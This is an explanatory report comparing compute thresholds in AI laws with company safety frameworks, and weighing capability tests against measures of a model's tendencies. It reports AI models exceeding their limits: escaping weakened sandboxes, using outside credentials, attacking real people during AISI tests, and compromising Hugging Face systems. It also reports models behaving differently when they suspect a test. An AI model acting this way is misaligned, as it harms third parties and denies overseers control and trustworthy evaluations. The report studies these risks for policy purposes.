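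Outsiders can also, in principle, check a developer's estimate of training compute. Cloud companies know how many chips a customer rented and for how long, so they could confirm the estimate without seeing the model's design. This is harder in practice because, according to Erben and colleagues, about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, and it is unclear whether the AI Act lets officials demand cloud companies' records. Some developers also belong to the same company as their cloud provider. For now, a regulator would mostly compare a developer's documents with one another.

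The strongest reason for using compute is that models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. Epoch AI, a research organisation that follows trends in AI, compared 231 language models and found that those with more training compute were generally better at predicting the next word of a text. However, Erben and colleagues report that compute correlates only weakly with average performance across many tasks and does not reliably predict performance on any single task. This seriously limits its usefulness in a safety rule, because the danger often lies in a single skill, such as finding flaws in software.

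### Working out the figure

The 6 in the formula 6 × N × D (N parameters, D training tokens) is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Running the token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards to calculate how each parameter should change takes about four more.

For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the estimate is:

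6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This is more than three times the EU's threshold but about a third of California's. The developer would have to notify the European Commission about the model, but it would not be a frontier model under California law.

The example is close to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for that model, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10^25 from a more detailed calculation by Erben and colleagues. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, N is the number used per token.

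Developers can also estimate compute from their hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, each chip's top speed, the share of that speed the chips achieved and the training time. Meta used 16,384 chips that can each perform about 10^15 operations a second. If they ran at 40% of top speed, which is in the middle of the normal range, they would take about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations. For 23 models with enough published information to use both methods, the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. A difference of that size matters only for models close to a threshold.

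### The triggers compared

| Text | Training compute (FLOP) | Other conditions | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | General-purpose model; the provider can contest the presumption | In force, with fines since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Foundation model; extra duties if the developer's revenue exceeds $500 million | In force since 1 January 2026 |
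| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 | Same as California | Signed; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10^26 or more | Cutting-edge technology; likely to have a wide and significant impact on fundamental rights | In force since 22 January 2026, with most fines deferred |
| Great American AI Act | More than 10^26 | Foundation model; developer's revenue above $50 million, with extra duties above $500 million | Discussion draft |

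In the EU, crossing the compute threshold creates a presumption that the provider can contest. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that its model will cross it. A provider that contests the presumption before training has no test results to offer, so Erben and colleagues suggest that it could compare the planned design with existing models. Article 51 of the AI Act also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with the technology.

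California's law is less flexible. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025). A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for "generality of output" and adaptable to many tasks. How well a model performs does not affect whether it counts as a frontier model. Every frontier developer must publish a basic report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

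New York's RAISE Act now uses the same definitions almost word for word (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). An earlier version used compute to identify large developers as well as their models. The amendment replaced the compute test for developers with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

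South Korea combines a compute threshold of 10^26 with two other conditions. A model must also use cutting-edge technology and be likely to have a widespread and significant impact on fundamental rights (Shin & Kim, *AI Basic Act Update*, 2026). The technology condition concerns how the model works, while the impact condition depends heavily on who uses it and for what. When the law took effect in January 2026, the government believed that no existing model in the world met all three conditions (Jie, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, 2026), though some may still have passed 10^26. The government is also deferring investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious social harm such as loss of life (International Trade Administration, *South Korea AI Basic Act*).

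The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a proposed federal law, borrows heavily from California's law, repeating its 10^26 threshold, the phrase "generality of output" and the $500 million test. Its main change to the trigger is a minimum revenue of $50 million, below which a company is not a frontier developer.

The minimum would spare small companies some paperwork, but it could also exempt a well-funded one. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that 10^25 FLOP of training cost about $7 million, which would put 10^26 at about $70 million. A start-up could raise and spend that much before selling anything. The draft would then give it no duties as a frontier developer, even if its model were the most capable in the world. California would still require it to publish a report and disclose incidents.

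Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the draft for comment on 4 June 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). A separate bill drawn from it, the FRONTIER Act, followed in July, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). By 17 September, House committees had approved eleven AI bills, but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The draft would override state laws that specifically target the development of AI models, probably including much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* says that this provision would expire after three years.

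### Harms that compute does not measure

The three American texts use compute to decide which models they cover, but the harms they list depend on other properties. In SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of three things:

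- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or commit what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evade the control of its developer or user

New York's list is the same, and the federal draft's is close to it. Help with a weapon depends on capability. The condition about human oversight concerns autonomy. Evading control takes some capability, but it also depends on propensity, or whether the model tends to try.

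Training compute is reasonable evidence of how well a model could advise someone on weapons, because models trained with more compute have tended to know more and reason better. It is much weaker evidence of how autonomously a model operates, because training compute is the same whether an employee approves the model's every command or the model runs alone overnight. The federal draft defines an AI model as a set of parameter values, which has no autonomy by itself.

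Suppose a criminal uses a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP to attack hospitals and leaves it to work alone. The attack could match the description in SB 53 in every respect except the model's training compute, and the developer would have had no duty to look for the risk. The wording about oversight also excludes some attacks by models trained with more compute. If a gang uses a frontier model to shut down a power grid and a member approves each step, the attack arguably has meaningful human oversight and so falls outside the second item on the list, even though the damage would be the same. None of the three texts defines "meaningful".

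But a trigger does not have to match the harm exactly. Compute determines which developers must look for these dangers, and SB 53 then requires the large ones to assess their models' capabilities and manage the risk that a model will get around oversight inside the company. The drafters could reasonably have assumed that only a very large model could carry out a billion-dollar cyberattack by itself. That assumption about how much capability autonomous action requires becomes less reliable as smaller models improve.

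### Cheaper routes to the same ability

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, models once needed about 34 billion parameters to reach 80% accuracy. Erben and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers raised the score of a 1.3-billion-parameter model from 45% to 68% by training it on high-quality synthetic data, using about 2% more compute. A model with 125 million parameters reached 63%.

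These were results on one easy benchmark, and the small models seemed to lack the larger ones' ability to reason across subjects. That is only partly reassuring, because a model can be dangerous with one narrow skill. If the compute needed for a given skill halved every year, a skill that first appeared at 10^26 FLOP would need only 10^25 after about three years and four months. A fixed American threshold would cover the first models with that skill and miss the later ones. (Specialised biology models can fall below the thresholds for a different reason, because they need far less compute in the first place.)

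Distillation, training a small model on a stronger one's outputs, makes the problem worse because the small model benefits from compute that someone else used. The distilled DeepSeek model that outscored GPT-4o in Burden and colleagues' test had only 14 billion parameters. By the formula, a model of that size would reach 10^25 FLOP only after training on about 119 trillion tokens, eight times as many as in the worked example, so it was almost certainly below the EU's threshold. Erben and colleagues would count the compute the stronger model uses to produce training signals for a particular small model, but not the compute used to train the stronger model itself. The definitions in SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not mention distillation.

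Reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from their scores, poses a further difficulty because it can add a lot of ability with little compute. DeepSeek spent roughly 20% of its R1 model's compute on training after the initial phase, and the gains in reasoning were disproportionately large. Erben and colleagues propose that developers should not normally have to track techniques that together use less than 20% of a model's total compute. R1's later training would have been right at the limit of that exemption. Regulators could still ask for the details, but only if they already suspected that the technique mattered.

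It is also unclear how much of this work to count. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, used about 540 times as much compute to generate each move as to learn from it. A developer that put only the learning into the 6 × N × D formula would miss nearly all of the compute. Erben and colleagues would count the compute for both, because the moves were useful only for training that program. They would leave out compute used to generate synthetic data that other developers could reuse, although they acknowledge that recital 111 of the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. The American texts include reinforcement learning in the total but do not specify whether the discarded attempts count.

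Compute thresholds can also miss companies that modify other people's models. In California and New York, a modified model's compute includes the original training run, so a fine-tuned version of a frontier model is probably still a frontier model. But a company is a frontier developer only if it has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold itself. A firm that used little compute to train a freely available model to write malicious code would therefore appear to have no duties under either law.

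A training compute threshold doesn't count the compute a model uses when it runs. A model can often solve harder problems if it writes out a long chain of reasoning, or produces a hundred answers and selects the best, but neither changes its training compute. A bigger computing budget at the time of use is an affordance, like access to the internet. Erben and colleagues leave it out of the threshold because they expect other companies to add these techniques after release. This reason is weak for OpenAI's o1, one of their examples, because OpenAI built the extra reasoning into the product.

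### Too many models above the line

The evidence so far suggests that the thresholds are too high to catch every dangerous model. But the independent experts who chaired work on the safety part of the EU's Code of Practice worried that 10^25 was too low. Providers can follow this voluntary code to comply with the AI Act. In a statement published with the code's *Safety & Security Chapter* in July 2025, the chairs explained that they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers. The threshold applied to a handful of models when the Act passed, but they cited estimates that it would apply to hundreds within a few years.

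The comparison is a little loose, since one provider can release dozens of models, but the chairs' concern was reasonable. The code's obligations are demanding, and the Commission has limited staff to check compliance. The chairs suggested raising the threshold, giving providers a fast way to contest the presumption, or adding triggers based on capability. They also proposed that the Commission announce it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier.

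The forecasts are very uncertain. Erben and colleagues projected the number of models above 10^25 FLOP for August 2025, January 2026 and August 2026, and their estimates ranged from 25 to 2,007. They recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP and aiming to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models, with a review twice a year.

If the compute used to train notable models keeps growing four- to fivefold a year, as it did between 2018 and 2024, a tenfold increase in the threshold would be outgrown in about a year and a half. Erben and colleagues also consider a threshold that moves automatically, for example one set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. It would stay close to the frontier, but developers would find it hard to know in advance whether their next model would be covered.

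Whether the threshold should go up or down depends on its purpose. If regulators want early notice of what new models can do, they should raise it as the largest training runs grow. If they want to cover every model with a particular dangerous ability, they should lower it as training becomes more efficient. Erben and colleagues choose early notice, which fits the AI Act's relative definition of high-impact capabilities. They argue that an ability can become less risky over time because society builds defences, which other AI models can help with. That is plausible for cyberattacks, since defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws. It is less convincing for biological weapons, because a vaccine takes much longer to produce and distribute than a software update.

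### Compute as a first filter

The best defence of training compute is that it only has to select models for closer examination. *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes this case and calls compute the most suitable metric available for the purpose. (Heim also worked on the Joint Research Centre study, so the paper and the study are not independent.) Direct tests of capability measure something closer to what regulators care about, but a developer can run them only once a model exists.

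Critics reply that the link between compute and capability is breaking down. One of them, Hooker, argues that smaller models often outperform larger ones and that neither the 10^25 nor the 10^26 threshold has a clear scientific basis. Erben and colleagues concede that there is no obvious answer to where the threshold should be, but they point out that the leading developers have tended to put their efficiency savings into even larger training runs. If two companies have the same improved method, the one with the much larger data centre will usually build the stronger model. Small models can therefore overtake last year's large ones while the biggest training runs still produce most of the strongest models. This supports using compute to identify the most capable models, but it doesn't show that all less capable models are safe.

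Another argument for a compute threshold is that wrongly including a harmless model does little harm. Its developer, which could afford tens of millions of dollars of training, has to write reports and run some tests. Missing a dangerous model is worse, because its developer may have no safety duties at all. A compute threshold therefore needs to be combined with another way to cover smaller models, like the Commission's power to designate them. The definitions in the American texts don't provide one.

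California's legislators acknowledged this weakness in SB 53, writing that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose a significant catastrophic risk and require another law. They told the state's Department of Technology to recommend any changes to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer by 1 January 2027, and every year after that. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Compute does well on all three criteria. The department must also consider whether the definition still applies to models at the frontier, but it does not have to check whether the definition covers the models that could cause the harms in the Act.

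## What do AI companies' safety frameworks measure?

AI companies' safety frameworks mostly measure capability, although some newer thresholds also depend on how a company uses a model and what it connects the model to. Laws such as SB 53 leave each large developer to set out in its framework which dangers it will look for and what it will do if it finds them. The frameworks predate these laws and, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research organisation GovAI, served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

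A typical framework starts with a disaster a model might cause, such as an attack with a biological weapon the model helped make. The company defines a capability threshold, the level of ability at which that disaster becomes realistic, and tests new models against it. If a model reaches the threshold, the company adds safeguards. No leading company has a threshold for sentience, though a few companies address sentience in separate policies on model welfare.

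### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. It has four thresholds, in a column headed "Capability or usage threshold".

Two of the thresholds test a model's ability to help with chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain a weapon with catastrophic potential and use it. It reaches the higher one if it can replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

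In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on the model's safety tests, put the model above the lower threshold and, with some uncertainty, below the higher one. The policy's safeguards at the lower threshold include programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content, exemptions for trusted users and protection against theft of the model. Anthropic released the model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is for the general public and has extra safeguards that block some work in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 is available to vetted organisations and has looser safeguards. Both forms use the same underlying model, so they have the same capability but differ in what Anthropic permits people to do with it.

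Anthropic's threshold for misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, combines several properties. It covers AI systems that are "highly relied on", have extensive access to sensitive assets, and have a moderate capacity for subterfuge and for "autonomous, goal-directed operation". Reliance describes how a system is used, access is an affordance, and the other two properties are capabilities. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first to systems that AI companies use heavily in their own work, because these systems could influence how their successors are trained and tested.

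Anthropic's trigger deliberately combines capabilities with access. This is sensible, because a model can do little damage if it can deceive people but has no access to anything important, or if it has wide access but cannot plan. The trigger depends on what a system could do "if directed toward this goal", not on its propensity to do it. Propensity matters at the next stage, where Anthropic recommends that developers gather evidence that their models lack the propensity to deceive, manipulate or sabotage.

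The last threshold, for automated research, covers several fields, but for now Anthropic tests only for AI research. A model reaches the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. It also reaches the threshold if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

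In the policy's example of doubled progress, a developer normally triples its compute each year, and better methods make each unit of compute three times as effective. The effective scale of training therefore grows 3 × 3 = 9 times in a year and 9 × 9 = 81 times in two. Progress has doubled when the 81-fold increase takes only one year. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve this, because their work is only one of the inputs to progress.

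The doubling test measures the pace of a company's progress, which depends on more than the ability of its models. Two companies could have identical models, and only the one with enough chips to use the models' ideas might cross the threshold. Anthropic clarified in July that it will not treat the threshold as crossed if AI tools merely offset a slowdown from other causes, even if progress would be far slower without the tools. The rule makes sense given Anthropic's aim of catching the point at which AI starts to improve AI at an accelerating rate, but "capability threshold" is a misleading name for it.

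In November 2026, Anthropic said in a filing with US securities regulators that it had met the threshold because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier, it had published its assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2. It did not consider the model to have met the threshold, but called this judgement uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the first is about the company's expected progress and the second is about a single model.

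METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, also reached mixed conclusions. METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed with Anthropic that the company's models posed a low catastrophic risk in July, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

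Crossing the threshold does not automatically stop development. Anthropic plans other measures at that level, including detailed logs of all critical AI development work and ambitious research on security. If it removes important information from a public risk report on such models, it must give outside reviewers a fuller version. It commits to delay only in certain circumstances, for example if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. According to GovAI, the original 2023 policy was stricter because Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards were not ready for the next level. The company now argues that if one developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections could set the pace of AI development.

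Anthropic can still choose to pause. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "tracked categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. If a model reaches High, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have them during development.

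Astra became the first model to reach the Critical threshold, which it did in cybersecurity. OpenAI explained in *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) that "with the right tools and access" the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-protected systems, "without a person guiding each step". The threshold includes affordances and autonomy as well as skill, but it still measures an ability, because it concerns what the model could do alone with the right tools and access, whether or not anyone lets it.

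The tests match that wording fairly well. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tested whether GPT-6 Astra could break into a simulated company network with its safeguards switched off. The Institute reported in December 2026 that the model had succeeded without help in every completed run, and took this as support for the Critical rating. But no one was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model extra access at the start.

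OpenAI is replacing the framework. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI announced the rewrite in August, after Astra had come close to the Critical threshold. OpenAI still used the 2025 thresholds when it rated Astra two weeks later.

OpenAI has a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with EU and Californian law. It defines risk levels for cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Manipulation and loss of control have no tracked category of their own in the 2025 framework, so the law appears to have led OpenAI to formally grade more dangers.

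### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in September 2025, covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. It also has thresholds for "instrumental reasoning". A model reaches the lower threshold if it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company can no longer rule out the model seriously undermining human control. Google DeepMind tests for this with tasks that require stealth or knowledge of the model's own circumstances, and suggests automatic monitoring of the model's written reasoning as a safeguard. This is another test of ability, even though its purpose is to guard against misalignment, because a model that could deceive its overseers reaches the threshold even if it never would deceive them.

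Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta would stop developing a model that reached the highest threshold, which applied if the model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic scenario. Because of the word "uniquely", whether a model met this threshold depended partly on what else was available. A model could fall below it without losing any ability if a competitor released an equally helpful one.

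xAI, the developer of the Grok models, addressed loss of control in its August 2025 framework using MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure contradicts the beliefs it states when not under pressure. The company would release a model only if it was dishonest in fewer than half of the cases. Few of these frameworks limit a propensity, but this limit is very lenient, since a model that lied 49% of the time would pass.

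Having a framework is only weak evidence of good practice. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies on their overall safety work, gave xAI a failing grade and dropped it from fourth place to seventh. Meta rose from sixth to fourth, and Anthropic came first.

### How the meaning of "autonomy" changed

AI companies have used "autonomy" to mean several things. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) made "model autonomy" one of four risk categories, alongside cybersecurity, weapons and persuasion. A model would be rated critical in this category if it could survive and copy itself on the internet with minimal instruction, steal its own parameters, or carry out AI research entirely alone. These skills are quite different, and a model could have one without the others. For example, a model that is excellent at AI research might be unable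 to rent a server under a false name.

In 2025, OpenAI separated AI self-improvement from self-replication and "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. Self-improvement became a tracked category in its safety framework, while the other two moved to a list of subjects for further research and do not trigger the framework's safeguards on their own. The new version was clearer than the 2023 one, but under it a model could become much better at working alone for long periods without crossing a threshold, unless the improvement showed up in cybersecurity, weapons or AI research.

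Anthropic's policy changed similarly. The 2023 version had a threshold for autonomous replication that required stronger safeguards. In 2024 the company downgraded it to a checkpoint that required only more testing and preparation, because it had concluded that the abilities at that threshold did not justify the stronger safeguards. At the same time it added a threshold for AI research, which it split into two levels in 2025, one for automating the work of an entry-level researcher and one for dramatically accelerating progress. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in its record of policy changes that by February 2026 it was finding the lower level hard to rule out with confidence, and that its assessments had become "more subjective than we would like". The current version does not include that level.

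Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) still uses the word "autonomy" as a label: it discusses misalignment in high-stakes settings under the heading "Autonomy threat model 1". Most of that chapter is about whether the company's models have hidden abilities or harmful tendencies, and whether the company would catch them, rather than how much freedom it gives the models.

A less prominent rule concerns how autonomously a system actually runs, rather than what it could do alone. It requires Anthropic's risk reports to cover any unreleased model that the company deploys for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". Whether the rule applies depends on what Anthropic lets the model do, so the company could put the same model inside or outside the rule by changing how its staff supervise it.

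| Threshold | What sets it off | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | The model can significantly help people with basic training | Ability |
| Anthropic, misalignment | Heavy reliance, wide access, and some capacity for autonomy and subterfuge | Use, affordance and ability |
| Anthropic, automated research | The model can replace the research staff, or progress doubles | Ability, or the company's pace |
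| OpenAI, Critical cybersecurity | The model can find and exploit unknown flaws without step-by-step guidance | Ability, given tools |
| OpenAI, model autonomy (2023) | The model can replicate, escape or do AI research alone | Ability |
| Google DeepMind, instrumental reasoning | The model can understand its situation and evade basic oversight | Ability |
| Meta, highest level (2025) | The model uniquely enables a catastrophe | Ability, compared with what else is available |
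| xAI, loss of control (2025) | The model is dishonest in half or more of the test cases | Tendency |

Of the thresholds in the table, only Anthropic's misalignment threshold takes account of permission, through the access that a company grants. Companies control permission more directly than the other properties listed, so they may see it as a safeguard to adjust once a model has crossed a threshold. But a company can widen a model's permissions month by month without needing a new assessment under any of the other thresholds.

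### The EU code's three lists

The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice separates these properties more carefully than most company frameworks. Its first appendix lists sources of systemic risk in three groups, which providers consider when they work out what could go wrong with a model:

- capabilities, such as skill in cyberattacks, long-term planning, evading human oversight and automating AI research
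- propensities, such as misalignment with human intent, a tendency to hallucinate, disregard for the law and resistance to having its goals changed
- affordances and other circumstances, such as access to tools, the number of users, the way the provider releases the model and how easily someone could steal it

Autonomy is listed both among the capabilities, as an ability to operate autonomously, and among the affordances, where "degree of model autonomy" is the example given for the level of human oversight. Separating the two is right because the ability is a property of the model, while the people who use the model decide how much to oversee it.

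The code requires providers to consider all three groups but does not set a threshold for each. Providers define their own levels of systemic risk, and they can do so mainly in terms of capabilities. The affordances are also a very mixed group, which includes the balance between attack and defence in a field, a fact about the world and not about any one model.

Company frameworks cover these properties unevenly. Anthropic comes closest to covering them all. Its misalignment threshold includes access and reliance, and it promises to describe its models' "capabilities and propensities" in its risk reports. OpenAI treats propensity and affordance mainly as safeguards. Its 2025 framework suggests that the company could justify using a powerful model by showing that the model reliably follows human values or instructions, that overseers would catch harmful actions, or that the system around the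 model prevents them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from the time, welcomed the attention to misalignment inside the company but judged the proposed safeguards inadequate, partly because the framework did not say how certain OpenAI had to be that they worked.

### When a more capable model behaves better

Capability and propensity can move in opposite directions. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 was better than earlier models at finding security flaws but less inclined to break out of its sandbox, the closed environment it was supposed to work in (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

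For one test, Anthropic weakened the sandbox so that a model could reach things outside it. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, as the security news site Help Net Security reported in November. Mythos 5.2 would have been rated much safer than Mythos 5 under an accurate measure of this kind of misconduct alone, but more dangerous under an accurate measure of skill at cyberattacks alone.

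At a rate of 3.1%, a model that met 10,000 similar opportunities would take about 310 of them, compared with 3,900 for Mythos 5. Actual numbers should be far lower, because Anthropic made the sandbox weak on purpose, but even a low rate can produce frequent incidents when a company uses a model heavily.

Mythos 5 had already shown the same kind of behaviour outside a company's own tests. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested the model's skill at cyberattacks on a simulated network, with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute found no resulting harm.

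*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that when the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not lower the rate of attacks. When asked separately, the model often answered that such an attack would be harmful, so a failure to understand the harm apparently does not fully explain the attacks. Newer Claude models attacked less often.

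Affordances also contributed. The model could reach real people only because the institute had left internet access on, as was then its normal practice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a similar problem in four other incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

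These incidents led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in its September report on Mythos 5.1, which cited greater uncertainty after the disclosures. Anthropic had learned more about how its models behave and where its test environments leaked, neither of which a test of peak capability would show.

### Behaviour in tests and behaviour elsewhere

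The improvement from 39% to 3.1% may be partly an effect of testing, because models increasingly treat situations as possible tests and may behave better when they do. Cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, analyses the figures Anthropic published for Mythos 5.2. Investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity, and an AI judge then scored each test conversation from 1 to 10. A score of at least 6 meant that awareness of being tested appeared to influence a real choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of conversations, and three other recent Claude models reached it in between 32% and 36%.

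As Cheema points out, those scores do not measure the direction or size of the change in the model's behaviour. Awareness of a test might make a model more careful, or more reckless if it treats the targets as imaginary. One way to find out would be to compare its behaviour in similar situations with and without signs that it is being tested.

The UK AI Security Institute found the same trend by another method. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), it reported that an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an alignment test in 96% of cases. It also found that newer Claude models, which had attacked less often in its replayed scenario, more often described the situation as a test. Some of the difference between the old and new models is probably real, but these results cannot show how much.

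### Capability thresholds or limits on tendencies?

Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, and in a statement of its policy priorities, OpenAI called on Congress to pass mandatory "capability-based" safety rules. The main argument for this approach is that a model's capabilities limit the harm it can do in any circumstances. If a model cannot design a working virus, there is no need to test whether it would agree to. A tendency to refuse dangerous requests offers less protection because someone else may be able to remove it. A thief can retrain a stolen model to accept such requests, usually with far less effort than it takes to teach a weak model biology.

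Tendencies are also hard to measure. If a company runs a model 3,000 times and sees no sabotage, by a standard statistical rule it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 ÷ 3,000, or one in a thousand. To show that the rate is below one in a million, it would need about three million runs without sabotage. Either conclusion holds only if the model behaves the same way outside the tests. A developer can also change a tendency with an update. In its August report, Anthropic listed as one limit of its analysis that both capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale".

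Passing a capability test proves that a model has an ability, but failing one may mean only that the testers gave it poor instructions or the wrong tools. Companies therefore find it easier to show that a model has crossed a threshold than that it hasn't. Anthropic's growing difficulty in showing that its models hadn't crossed its old research threshold fits that pattern.

The more serious objection is that capability thresholds cannot separate safe models from dangerous ones once every leading model has crossed them. Anthropic anticipates this in its policy. When the risk of sabotage is merely plausible, a developer may be able to argue that its model lacks the necessary skill. As models improve, that argument fails, and the developer has to rely on monitoring, restricted access and evidence about what the model tends to do.

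Much of this disagreement comes from treating misuse and misalignment as one problem. Capability thresholds work well for misuse, where a person intends the harm, because a company should assume that someone will try to use any dangerous ability the model has. In misalignment, the harmful aim comes from the model itself, so two equally capable models can present very different risks. A company should still use capability to decide when it has to start worrying about misalignment, because capability is safer to rely on when there is little evidence about propensities. But capability alone cannot show whether a powerful model is safe enough to use, so the company also needs evidence about propensities and affordances, even if that evidence is imperfect.

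### Safety cases and rules for conduct

Developers can bring such evidence together in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already rely on safety cases. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and admitted that making them as rigorous as those in older industries would be hard.

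By November, OpenAI had begun to introduce a review before a model moves from research to use by its staff, and another before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes different protections at each stage. During research, the company contains models in sandboxes, which limits their affordances. When its staff start to use a model, the company tests the model's alignment and monitors its behaviour closely, which provides evidence about propensity. For models released to the public, it adds protection against misuse.

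This starts earlier than the 2025 framework did for most models, since a High rating required safeguards only before release. The earlier start fits the incidents of 2026, several of which happened during testing. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes one in which the company's models, running with reduced safeguards in internal tests, got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

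A safety case gives a company more freedom than a fixed threshold. The company can explain why a very capable model is safe inside a particular system, but it also chooses the evidence and, without outside review, judges its own argument. Anthropic similarly replaced detailed lists of safeguards for future models with a requirement to make a "strong argument". It acknowledges that companies may disagree widely about what counts as a good argument, and suggests that third parties should eventually decide.

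Microsoft instead starts with rules for how its models behave. Its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to the technology magazine *THE Journal*. A model must accept being shut down, and it must fail at a task rather than work around the rules to complete it. These requirements concern propensity and apply however capable the model is. An agent that found a password outside its sandbox would have to leave it alone, even if that meant reporting that it could not do the job.

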